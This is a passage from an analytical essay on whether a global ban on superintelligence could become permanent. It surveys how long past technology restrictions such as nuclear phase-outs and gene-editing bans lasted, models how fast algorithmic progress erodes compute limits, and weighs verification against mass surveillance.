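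Someone who would be content if humanity never built superintelligence can still oppose making a ban on it impossible to repeal. They would support much the same law as Grace or Lifland, and differ mainly in not minding if nobody ever repealed it.

### What remains of the first view's argument

The first view concluded that restricting advanced AI risks a loss comparable to extinction. The grounds for the fourth view damage different parts of that argument:

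| If this is right | What fails | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can ever make superintelligence safe | The conclusion, since a ban on superintelligence gives up only a future that was out of reach | The value of better technology, and the loss if a ban also blocks safe research |
| Humanity may freely renounce a technology | The claim that a freely chosen halt is a catastrophe | The objection to a halt that people did not choose or cannot reverse |
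| Only people who exist now or will exist anyway count | The loss of vast numbers of future lives | The loss to people now alive, which could be very large |
| A good future does not need technological maturity | The premise that most of the future's value depends on better technology, and with it the conclusion | The danger that a restricted civilisation dies out early |

These grounds don't affect the claim that governments might never lift a ban, and they don't guarantee that life under it would be good. Cremer and Kemp stipulate that their billion-year society is sustainable and fair, but they also warn that an authoritarian state could take over the extreme surveillance that Bostrom has discussed as a defence against dangerous technology. A permanent ban that needed similar surveillance would carry the same danger, so even people who are happy to live without superintelligence would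 have good reason to fear the ban.

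## How long past restrictions on technology have lasted

All four views leave open whether governments would ever lift a ban on AI. The closest evidence comes from past restrictions on other technologies. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett sorts moratoriums into two types. Some end quickly, such as the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA experiments, which join genetic material from different organisms. Others become indefinite bans, such as those on atmospheric nuclear tests and human cloning. Neither type includes restrictions that last for decades and then end. These are common, and most of the examples involve nuclear power.

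### Four cases from before the industrial age

Historians and archaeologists have revised or disputed all four of the cases usually cited to show that a society can give up a technology for centuries: Tasmania, Ming China, Tokugawa Japan and the Ottoman Empire. Only the Chinese and Japanese cases clearly involved a deliberate restriction.

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and its few thousand people are popularly said to have slowly forgotten skills their ancestors had. The archaeologist Rhys Jones found that bone tools and fish remains disappear from Tasmanian sites a little under 4,000 years ago, and in 1977 he wondered whether the Tasmanians had suffered a "slow strangulation of the mind". In 2004 Joseph Henrich proposed instead that in a small population with few experts to learn from, each generation may copy the hardest skills slightly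 worse than the last. Other researchers dispute his model, and some think Tasmanians gave up fishing because seals and shellfish fed them better. Their isolation ended with British settlement in 1803, and violence and disease killed most of them within decades. Nobody had banned bone tools, so the case shows at most what can happen to small isolated groups.

Between 1405 and 1433, the Chinese admiral Zheng He led seven enormous fleets around the Indian Ocean. Historians now say the Ming court ended these costly displays of imperial power mainly because it needed the money for its northern frontier. The popular story is that the court banned ocean-going ships and China turned away from the sea. The court did ban private overseas trade, but that was a separate policy that began in 1371, before Zheng He sailed. Merchants smuggled on a large scale until officials relaxed the ban in 1567, after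 nearly 200 years.

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers. The Tokugawa shoguns restricted who could make firearms from the early 1600s, but regional lords kept arsenals and farmers used guns to scare animals away from crops. Later historians found that the decline of warfare was a bigger change than the decline of guns, contrary to the story popularised by Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the samurai returned to the sword for more than two centuries. Without wars to fight, hardly anyone had a reason to improve the matchlock. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japanese lords rushed to buy and copy modern weapons.

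In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), the historian Kathryn Schwartz found no good evidence that the sultans banned printing on pain of death in 1485 and again in 1515, a claim she traced through European writers. Jewish printers worked in Istanbul from about 1493, and Armenian and Greek printers followed. Printing in Arabic script for Muslim readers became common only in the nineteenth century. Ibrahim Müteferrika had opened a press with the sultan's permission in the 1720s, but it produced only 17 titles. Scribes already served most readers, so weak demand is at least as good an explanation for the delay as prohibition.

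These cases are weak evidence that a government can easily suppress a useful technology for centuries. Many people evaded the Ming ban, and the Tokugawa controls worked during a long peace when better guns had little use. But foreign pressure ended Japan's complacency about weapons, and a worldwide ban on AI would leave no foreign country to apply that pressure.

### Pauses that ended within a few years

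In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments, which they feared might create dangerous microbes. Their letter also proposed an international meeting to decide how to proceed. Participants met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume with safety measures matched to the danger. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in June 1976 and began loosening them in 1978. As Grace points out, the guidelines still prohibited some experiments, so restrictions continued after the pause ended.

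Two pauses on biological research lasted well past their planned length without becoming permanent. In July 1976, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA research for three months. The city council extended the halt, then lifted it in February 1977 after a panel of residents had studied the risks. In 2012, influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that made bird flu easier to transmit between mammals. They resumed the experiments after a year.

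The bird flu work was gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities, sometimes including greater power to infect or harm people. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new experiments of this kind on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a special review of risky proposals. In May 2025 President Trump again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials wrote a stricter policy, which he gave them 120 days to do. A lifted restriction can evidently return, especially after an event like the COVID-19 pandemic has changed how people see the danger.

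The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops in 1998. Several governments said they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing, which it adopted in 2003. The United States, Canada and Argentina also complained to the World Trade Organization that year. Approvals resumed in May 2004, which opened the European market to more imports, but European farmers still grew hardly any of these crops, apart from one type of insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. In 2015 the EU allowed member countries to ban cultivation, and more than half did so in all or part of their territory. Throughout this period, farmers in North and South America planted genetically modified crops on a huge scale.

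### Bans that have held so far

The ban on atmospheric nuclear tests is the best example of a lasting international restriction. Barnett describes a moratorium that became a treaty, but leaves out that the moratorium collapsed first. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and exploded the largest bomb in history the next month. The three countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, after a new round of tests and the Cuban missile crisis. France and China refused to join, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

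The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty has no end date, although any member can withdraw with three months' notice. It has probably lasted because it required so little of its members. They could keep developing weapons by testing underground, and they could detect violations from far away. A ban on superintelligence would require much more, because it would have no similar exception that let development continue.

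Human reproductive cloning became a serious possibility in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. Dozens of countries have banned it, some of them before the announcement. Nobody has credibly shown that they cloned a person, even though there is no binding worldwide treaty and the United States has never passed a federal ban. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, and 34 countries voted against it, some because it also condemned cloning for medical research.

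Most countries with rules on the subject also forbid editing human genes in ways that children would inherit. Germany banned it in 1990. In 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies and found 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none that explicitly allowed it. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui went to prison for using edited embryos to produce twin girls, who were born in 2018. Grace considers this restraint striking because countries that might gain a competitive advantage from human genetic engineering have mostly avoided it without explicitly coordinating.

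The American restriction on embryo editing most closely matches Barnett's fear that restrictions will be extended endlessly. Since December 2015, Congress has barred regulators from considering applications to edit embryos intended for pregnancy. The ban is a clause in a yearly spending law and lapses unless Congress renews it. This expiry date has made little difference because few legislators want the ban to end, and Congress has renewed it repeatedly.

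### Open-ended restrictions that later weakened

Psychiatrists gave LSD to thousands of patients in the 1950s and 1960s. The United States placed LSD and similar drugs in its most restrictive legal category in 1970, and a United Nations treaty extended strict controls to most of the world the following year. Both still allowed research, but scientists needed special licences, funding dried up, and the subject became disreputable. American research on human volunteers almost stopped until 1990, when the psychiatrist Rick Strassman began giving people the drug DMT. Larger studies followed in the 2000s. These restrictions and the stigma therefore suppressed the field for about 20 years, and researchers revived it while the drugs remained illegal for ordinary use.

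In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration banned civilian aircraft from flying faster than sound over land because sonic booms disturbed people on the ground. The rule limited speed rather than noise, so manufacturers could not comply by building quieter aircraft. Concorde flew supersonically over the Atlantic from the 1970s until 2003, but no supersonic airliner replaced it. High fuel costs and the small number of suitable routes also discouraged manufacturers.

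In June 2025, when the ban was 52 years old, President Trump ordered the agency to repeal it within 180 days and to set a noise limit instead. His deadline for the final noise standard is June 2027, so replacing the old rule is due to take two years even with a president pushing for it. Airlines would then still have to wait for manufacturers to finish an aircraft worth buying.

### How American reactor construction nearly stopped

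According to *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, only two completed US nuclear reactors began construction after 1978. Both are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where work on them began in 2013. The United States never banned nuclear power, and reactors still produce about a fifth of its electricity, but AI Impacts includes it in its case studies of technologies that people resisted despite strong incentives.

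The study mainly blames regulation. Local protesters had some successes in the 1960s, including the cancellation of a plant at Bodega Bay in California, but they never defeated nuclear power nationally. Regulators kept adding safety requirements, sometimes to plants already under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. The study could not determine whether activists had planned this or whether regulators had no reason to care if anyone built new plants.

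Its estimate of the loss assumes that better rules would make nuclear electricity $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. If a fifth of American electricity then switched from coal to nuclear, the country would save $16 billion and about 20,000 lives a year. A switch from natural gas would save about 2,000 lives a year but hardly any money. Since the United States has already replaced much of its coal with gas, the current loss is probably closer to 2,000 lives a year.

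Regulation only partly explains why nuclear power stalled in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) blames repeated construction delays and cost overruns, and also cites safety concerns, long-lived waste and environmental damage. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made slow projects very expensive. Even with strong government support, the Vogtle reactors ran years late and billions of dollars over budget. AI Impacts notes that South Korea has built reactors for about a quarter of the American cost, so high costs are not inevitable, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of regulation from that of experience and good management.

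American nuclear policy has now changed direction. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) warns that efforts to loosen nuclear rules for the sake of AI could lead officials to tolerate more public exposure to radiation. In September 2026 regulators issued the first American construction permit for the BWRX-300, a small reactor, according to a headline in World Nuclear News' *Swiss citizens may get to vote on construction of new reactors* (2026). The reactor still has to be built, so it will be years before anyone knows whether the long stagnation has ended.

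### How Germany's three-month moratorium ended in closure

Germany is Barnett's main example of a temporary halt that became permanent, but he leaves out much of the history. No company began building a reactor in Germany after 1982. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed in 2000 to phase out the existing reactors and put the phase-out into law in 2002. Angela Merkel's government weakened that law in 2010, letting reactors run 12 years longer on average.

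On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. Three days later, Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel, announced a three-month moratorium on extending reactors' operating lives, and the government took the oldest reactors offline. By the end of June, parliament had voted overwhelmingly to close every reactor by 2022. The eight reactors already out of service never restarted. The government briefly postponed the last closures during the energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the final three reactors shut on 15 April 2023.

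Germany's parliament openly replaced the short moratorium with a different law rather than renewing it repeatedly. The new law largely restored a policy that the country had abandoned only months before. The German case is therefore weaker evidence that temporary measures tend to be extended than that a pause can give opponents of a technology an opportunity, if they already have a plan and a large following. A moratorium on AI could give its opponents the same opportunity.

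A study by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, which AI Impacts cites, estimated that shutting half of Germany's reactors added $1.6 billion a year in operating expenses and $1.8 billion in climate damage. Air pollution from the replacement power caused another 1,100 deaths a year. The benefits, from less waste and a lower risk of accidents, were worth only about $0.2 billion. Germany closed its last plants despite figures like these, and operators have since begun dismantling reactors, so repealing the law would no longer bring them back.

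### Other countries are reversing their phase-outs

A 2003 Belgian law banned new nuclear reactors and, according to the German broadcaster DW, required all existing ones to close by 2025. Parliament repealed it on 15 May 2025 by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgium reverses phase-out policy as Denmark reconsiders nuclear*. Governments had already postponed some closures and, after Russia invaded Ukraine, arranged for two reactors to run for another ten years. But two others had shut in 2022 and 2023. The same week as the repeal, Denmark's parliament approved a study of nuclear power, which it had ruled out in 1985.

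After the Chernobyl disaster, Italian voters turned against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and the country closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new reactors, but 94% of voters rejected the idea in 2011, three months after Fukushima. On 23 September 2026, almost four decades after the first referendum, the Senate gave final approval, by 81 votes to 51, to a law that prepares for a return to nuclear power, according to ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026). The law gives the government 12 months to write rules on licensing, safety, waste and sites, but does not authorise any reactors. A small reactor would cost an estimated 3 to 6 billion euros, and an energy adviser told ABC that private investors had limited interest.

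A survey in June found that about 55% of Italians supported new types of nuclear plant, and that young people who don't remember Chernobyl were the most enthusiastic. The fear behind a ban can fade, which complicates the worry that people would grow comfortable with an AI ban and never lift it. But Italians were regularly reminded of what they had given up because they imported nuclear electricity from their neighbours, and a worldwide AI ban would provide no such reminder.

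Two months after the Fukushima accident, Switzerland decided to phase out nuclear power. Voters approved the policy in 2017, and a ban on new reactors took effect in 2018, although the four existing reactors may run for as long as they are safe. Parliament backed lifting the ban in June 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power* (2026). Opponents then collected more than 131,800 signatures, well above the 50,000 needed to force a referendum, World Nuclear News reports. Voters will decide on 28 February 2027 whether to keep the ban, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027*.

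A restriction can remain in effect after the law behind it is repealed, as happened with Taiwan's nuclear phase-out. The Democratic Progressive Party wrote the phase-out into law after winning power in 2016. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026) reports that voters struck out that provision in a 2018 referendum, but a minister announced two months later that there would be no reactor restarts or extensions. Taiwan shut its last reactor, at the Maanshan plant, on 17 May 2025.

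Less than a year later, President Lai Ching-te, of the same party, said the government had begun a process that could restart the plant, according to Chao, in *'Non-nuclear' homeland revisited*. Regulators finished their technical review in September, according to Focus Taiwan's *KMT demands Lai apologize as nuclear power restart nears approval* (2026). On 28 November, about 62% of voters supported ending the "nuclear-free homeland" policy, by 7.4 million votes to 4.6 million. The vote does not authorise a restart. ABC News' *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (2026) says that the cabinet still wants assured safety, a solution for nuclear waste and social consensus, and that the plant could be running again in two years. A government opposed to the restart could keep claiming indefinitely that there is no social consensus.

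Much of the pressure for these reversals came from outside the nuclear industry. Russia's invasion of Ukraine made relying on imported fuel look dangerous, and electricity demand was rising, partly because of AI. Supporters of the Taiwanese referendum cited the needs of the island's chip and AI companies. Going without nuclear power had become harder, even though the technology had not suddenly become much safer.

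### What the cases have in common

The table leaves out Tasmania and Ottoman printing, because there is no good evidence that anyone imposed a ban.

| Restriction | Planned end? | Reach | What ended it or keeps it going | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ming ban on private sea trade, 1371 | No | One country | Smuggling; officials relaxed it | Nearly 200 years |
| Tokugawa gun controls, early 1600s | No | One country | Peace sustained them; foreign warships ended them | About 250 years |
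| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Yes | Worldwide, voluntary | Safety guidelines replaced it | Under 2 years |
| Funding for gain-of-function research, 2014 | Yes | United States | Special review replaced it; new suspension in 2025 | 3 years |
| Approval of genetically modified crops, 1998 | Yes, informally | European Union | New rules and trade pressure | 6 years |
| Atmospheric nuclear tests, 1963 | No | Most of the world, by treaty | Underground tests remained legal | 63 years so far |
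| Human reproductive cloning, 1990s | Mostly no | Most of the world, no binding treaty | Moral objections and little demand | About 30 years so far |
| Editing inheritable human genes, 1990s | Mostly no | Most of the world, no binding treaty | Moral and safety objections | Over 30 years so far in some countries |
| Psychedelic research, 1970 | No | Most of the world, by treaty | Scientists resumed work under licence | About 20 years |
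| Supersonic flight over land, 1973 | No | United States | President ordered repeal in 2025 | 52 years before the order |
| New reactors, after 1978 | No formal ban | United States | High costs sustained it; two reactors begun in 2013 | 35 years |
| Nuclear power, 2011 | Three months at first | Germany | Parliament made the phase-out permanent | 15 years so far |
| Nuclear power, 1987 | No | Italy | New law in 2026, no reactors yet | 39 years |
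| Nuclear power, 2003 | No | Belgium | Parliament repealed it in 2025 | 22 years |
| New reactors, 2018 | No | Switzerland | Parliament voted to lift it; referendum in 2027 | Nearly 9 years so far |
| Nuclear power, 2016 | No | Taiwan | Voters rejected the policy in 2026; no restart yet | 10 years |

Five of the 14 modern restrictions covered most of the world. Scientists ended the recombinant DNA pause and revived psychedelic research, but the restrictions on atmospheric nuclear tests, cloning and inheritable gene editing remain. The other nine covered one country or the European Union. Five of those have ended at least on paper or in part, governments or voters have moved against three more, and only Germany's remains firmly in place. Restrictions that cover most of the world seem more likely to last, but five cases are very few, and most of the lasting ones concern things that hardly anyone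 was trying to sell.

A planned end made a larger difference. Four of the modern restrictions began with one, and three of those ended within about six years. In all three, someone had said what should replace the halt, such as safety guidelines or a labelling law. The fourth, Germany's moratorium, had an end date but no agreed replacement, and opponents of nuclear power supplied the replacement. The restrictions that began without a planned end and have since ended lasted about 20 to 39 years.

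Restrictions also seem to last longer when people have substitutes for what is banned. Countries that gave up nuclear power could burn gas or import electricity, and they began to reconsider when those alternatives became expensive or risky. Countries that agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere could still test them underground, and people who want children rarely need cloning. People who kept ordinary AI would likewise have less reason to demand an end to a ban on superintelligence.

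These figures are fairly good evidence for a modest version of Barnett's fear. At least nine of the 14 modern restrictions lasted more than ten years, so a generation-long halt to AI would not be unusual. The figures can't show that a halt would last forever, because the oldest modern restriction here is only 63 years old.

National bans on nuclear power allow a rough estimate of how long restrictions on a technology last. The bans in Austria (since 1978), Italy, Belgium, Germany and Switzerland have together been in force for about 133 years, and two of them have ended. That implies a ban has about a 1.5% chance of ending each year, or 14% each decade. If that rate stayed constant, a ban would have a little more than a one in five chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. If Swiss voters lift their ban in February, the estimated chance of lasting a century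 will fall to about one in ten.

The assumption of a constant rate is weak because both endings happened within 16 months, after decades without any, and the same war and rise in electricity demand helped cause both. Bans on one technology therefore tend to begin and end in waves. Ending a single worldwide ban on AI would require its own change in circumstances, and the ban might remove the kind of foreign competition and experience that helped change minds about nuclear power.

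### Why the cases may be unrepresentative

These cases aren't a random sample. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations in which people gave up a valuable technology because of harms to others. It has investigated nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists a dozen or so other possible cases, from airships to fracking, without examining them. Such a collection can show that people sometimes resist strong incentives, but not how often, because it leaves out technologies that people tried and failed to restrict.

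Short restrictions are also easy to forget. One of the short ones Barnett counts is a partial American moratorium on genetic screening in 2013, when regulators stopped 23andMe from selling health reports directly to customers. The company began selling some of them again in 2015, and few people outside the industry remember the episode. If many others like it have been forgotten, the share of restrictions that last is lower than the table suggests.

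There is also a bias in the other direction. If a restriction stops a technology before anyone learns what it can do, people may never realise that they lost something, and no historian will write about it. Every list probably leaves out long bans on promising but undeveloped technologies. It is hard to say which bias is larger, so the proportions in the table are a poor basis for predicting what would happen to AI.

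Even in well-known cases of restraint, the temptation to use the technology may be weaker than it seems. AI Impacts estimates that reflecting sunlight with particles in the upper atmosphere would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring global benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. No country does this. According to the group's case study of geoengineering, opposition from most climate scientists makes research hard to fund, and environmental groups campaign against particular experiments. But no company could collect those global benefits as revenue. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says that uncertainty about who could capture the value is the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

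### Does AI's profitability make it different?

AI Impacts expects developers to capture the value of AI more easily than anyone could capture the value of nuclear power or geoengineering. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay about restricting AI, says that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, whereas a reactor takes much longer to pay for itself. The commenter therefore thinks strict regulation would be harder to pass for AI than for nuclear power.

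The cases offer some support for this. Recombinant DNA became the basis of a large industry, and its moratorium was the shortest in the table. The biotechnology company Genentech opened in 1976, two months before the American guidelines appeared. But scientists had planned the end of the moratorium before much of an industry existed to lobby for it, so profit can't be the main explanation. Nuclear power companies in Germany also had large sums at stake, and they failed to prevent the country's phase-out.

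Social norms may be weaker against AI too. The taboo on geoengineering research worked in a tiny field, and even there it was fragile. AI Impacts reports that after the editor of a leading climate journal broke it in 2006, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold in two years. AI already has an enormous research community, and many of its members have built their careers on it. A taboo strong enough to stop them would be harder to create, and harder to maintain because people would remember a successful industry.

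Profitability should therefore make a halt less likely to begin and more likely to end. But these effects are linked, because a government that banned AI despite the money at stake would probably be responding to a severe accident or very strong public fear, and the same fear would help keep the ban in place. Estimates of how long a ban would last should assume circumstances in which the industry had already failed to prevent one.

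None of the 14 modern restrictions combined large private profits with a binding worldwide ban. The nearest parallel is probably the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants and spray gases that damage the ozone layer. AI Impacts lists it among the cases it hasn't investigated. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, every country eventually joined, and the restriction still holds. But manufacturers could sell other chemicals instead, and they had much less to lose than AI companies would.

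## Whether a worldwide ban could be enforced indefinitely

A permanent ban on superintelligence would have to hold everywhere, because a single violation could end the ban and the world might not survive the result. Nuclear non-proliferation has never met that standard, though the world has survived the exceptions. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took effect in 1970, and nine countries now have them, four more than the treaty recognises.

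A loosely enforced ban would end when somebody broke it, perhaps in secret and with little attention to safety. Permanent stagnation would then be unlikely, but there might be a substantial risk of extinction. A tightly enforced ban could last much longer, but its enforcers would need so much power over everyone else that this could itself be catastrophic. Enforcement also gets harder as technology improves, so a loose ban would have to be tightened to last.

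### How fast a computing limit wears out

Most proposals limit how much computation developers may use to train a model. As Peter Barnett warned, better training methods wear such a limit out. Suppose governments set the limit at a fraction *c* of the computation needed for a dangerous system, and the amount needed falls by a factor of *a* each year. The limit then lasts *T* years, where

*T* = ln(1/*c*) / ln(*a*)

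If the limit is one thousandth of the initial requirement and the requirement falls threefold each year, the limit lasts *T* = 6.91/1.10, or about 6.3 years. If restrictions on research halve the logarithmic rate of progress, the requirement falls by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, each year, and the limit lasts 12.6 years.

The usual estimate of algorithmic progress is threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates, all between threefold and fourfold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is about tenfold. Ho includes gains from post-training, when developers refine a model after its main training. Older estimates mostly omit these gains. At Ho's rate, the limit would last three years, or six with the research restrictions. The evidence is poor, and Ho's 80% range runs from twofold to fiftyfold.

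*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a lower estimate, but that estimate mainly measures the computation needed to run a model, not to train one.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Limit lasts | With research at half pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, low end | 2× | 10 years | 20 years |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| Usual figure | 3× | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |
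| Ho, best guess | 10× | 3 years | 6 years |
| Ho, high end | 50× | 1.8 years | 3.5 years |

By Ho's best guess, a limit ten times lower would last only one year longer, or two years longer with the research restrictions. To make the original limit last a century, governments would have to slow research to 3% of its present pace.

Progress would probably slow under a ban even without such restrictions. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that many of the measured gains come from larger training runs, because some new methods help more at larger scales. Epoch AI describes a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a tiny training run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. A ban that stopped runs from growing would remove much of this benefit.

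Some of the fastest estimates also include progress that a ban would prevent. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly developers match an ability that somebody has already reached. One way to catch up is to train a small model on a larger one's answers, which nobody could do if a ban had kept the larger, dangerous model from being built. The slower rows of the table are therefore probably closer to the rate of progress under a well-enforced ban.

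They would be far too slow, however, if the AI systems that the ban still allowed could improve AI by themselves. Tadepalli models AI systems taking over a growing share of AI research while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. In 49% of the simulations, progress kept accelerating. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the inputs are so uncertain. Still, a lasting ban might have to control how people use permitted systems as well as which new ones they train.

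### How long rivals would keep an agreement

More chips make a ban harder to enforce even if algorithms don't improve. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries, one six months behind the other, that pause AI development together but keep adding chips. If the country that is behind secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. If it waited two years to resume, it would need only 5.7 months, which would leave the leader much less time to notice and respond.

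Inspections would have to improve to make up for this. Let *w* be the months available to respond, and *m* the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect a secret programme. In Gan's example, deterring the follower requires *m* to be at least 0.383/*w*, but neither country will pay for an *m* above 0.0556, because the inspections would then cost more than the pause is worth to it. Both conditions can hold only while *w* is at least 6.9 months. It falls below that after 18.9 months, and the agreement is then no longer workable. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement workable for 31.8 months, while doubling the cost makes it unworkable from the start.

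These dates depend on payoffs that Gan assumed for illustration, and on AI computing power doubling every six months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a doubling time of nine months for new capacity worldwide, which would let the agreement last longer. If countries stopped making AI chips, the response time in the model would stop shrinking.

Even while the agreement works, inspectors in the model would have only a 32% chance of catching a violation in time. That is enough to deter a government that weighs its interests carefully, but it is poor protection against one that would cheat anyway. Under a permanent ban, some government would eventually do so.

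### The argument that a lasting ban needs a police state

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett argues that keeping a ban in place for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, although he calls this conclusion uncertain. He points out that governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, because a country gains by becoming one. A country that broke an AI ban might gain far more, perhaps becoming richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He therefore thinks a long ban would probably require a world government, and possibly wars against countries that refused to join.

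The comparison with tax havens exaggerates how easily a small country could defy the ban. A tax haven needs only a favourable law, whereas an AI programme needs chips that other countries can refuse to sell. Governments that believed superintelligence would kill everyone would also have a much stronger reason to intervene than they have ever had over taxes.

Matthew Barnett's argument gets stronger as AI gets cheaper. He suggests, based on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, that about 10^24 operations could eventually be enough to train human-level AI. In 2023 that much computation cost about $1 million. About 300 gaming graphics cards, each performing 10^14 useful operations a second, could do it in a year. To prevent that, governments would have to control sales of ordinary computers. They would also have to stop researchers from sharing better algorithms, and Barnett notes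 that such sharing is normally considered free speech.

Barnett illustrates the danger with Nick Bostrom's essay "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn one. He hypothesises that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can do little to prevent crimes, nations struggle to act together, and a few people would be willing to destroy civilisation even if it greatly harmed them.

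Surviving a black ball might require extreme surveillance. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that sends everything to computers for analysis. When the computers flag something suspicious, an officer looks at the feed and can send a drone or the police. AI would be a black ball if anyone with a few hundred graphics cards could build a superintelligence that killed everyone. The hypothesis does not show that this will happen. Bostrom also called giving up technology in general "exceedingly unpromising".

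*Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, proposes two alternatives to mass surveillance. The first is to map possible technologies in advance, so that governments can find the few dangerous ones and leave the rest alone. The second is for governments to fight totalitarianism, because Ćirković thinks repression creates many of the people who want to destroy civilisation. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after suffering in China's Cultural Revolution. If he is right, a regime that watched everyone might create more such people. This is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for it, and Ćirković doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

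Matthew Barnett also worries that the damage would outlast the ban. He notes that East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification. But East Germans brought down their police state after 40 years, so the example is better evidence that a police state's effects can persist than that people can never recover their freedom. Barnett would accept a global police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he did not think the evidence came close to showing this.

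The same dispute came up at The New York Times' DealBook Summit in November 2026, where Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*). He said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but that companies had blocked them for years. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing such a pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

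Hodak's objection is weak for the next few years because Hendrycks wants to stop only the largest training runs, which take place in huge data centres that are hard to hide. The objection would be much stronger if the pause lasted until small groups could train equally capable systems on their own hardware.

### Enforcement without mass surveillance

Governments could enforce a ban by monitoring chip factories instead of people. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) describe a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. Few factories can make these chips, so rival countries could use satellite images and electricity monitoring to check that production had stopped. The researchers think this might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on research or existing chips.

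That seems optimistic if algorithms keep improving at anything like Ho's rate. After six years of tenfold progress a year, developers could do as much with today's chips as they could now do with a million times as many. The moratorium would work much better if progress depends on ever larger training runs, and old chips would also gradually fail. But it could do a lot of harm outside AI, because the most advanced factories also make processors for phones and ordinary computers. Shutting them down permanently would bring general stagnation closer. Governments may have to hold back much more technology if they want to avoid watching people.

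Arms control offers another model of enforcement. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into nuclear sites despite deep distrust, and neither had to spy on its whole population. Peter Barnett cites this as a precedent for inspecting data centres, although he thinks today's leaders are unlikely to agree to such inspections. If governments could not trust the monitoring equipment, they could switch off their AI chips and let rivals confirm that the power was off, but they would then lose the benefits of existing AI as well.

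Inspections can also reveal military secrets. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to verify an agreement can threaten a country's security. Gan's model includes only the resources that monitoring uses, so it may overestimate how long countries would keep an agreement.

A ban could also be narrow. According to *Pause For Thought*, participants in the 2023 debate that included Matthew Barnett's essay broadly agreed that a successful pause would stop frontier models, such as those trained with more computation than GPT-4, and treat smaller ones much more leniently. Hendrycks would exempt specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and let companies keep selling access to their existing models. People who could still use these systems would have less reason to break the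 ban.

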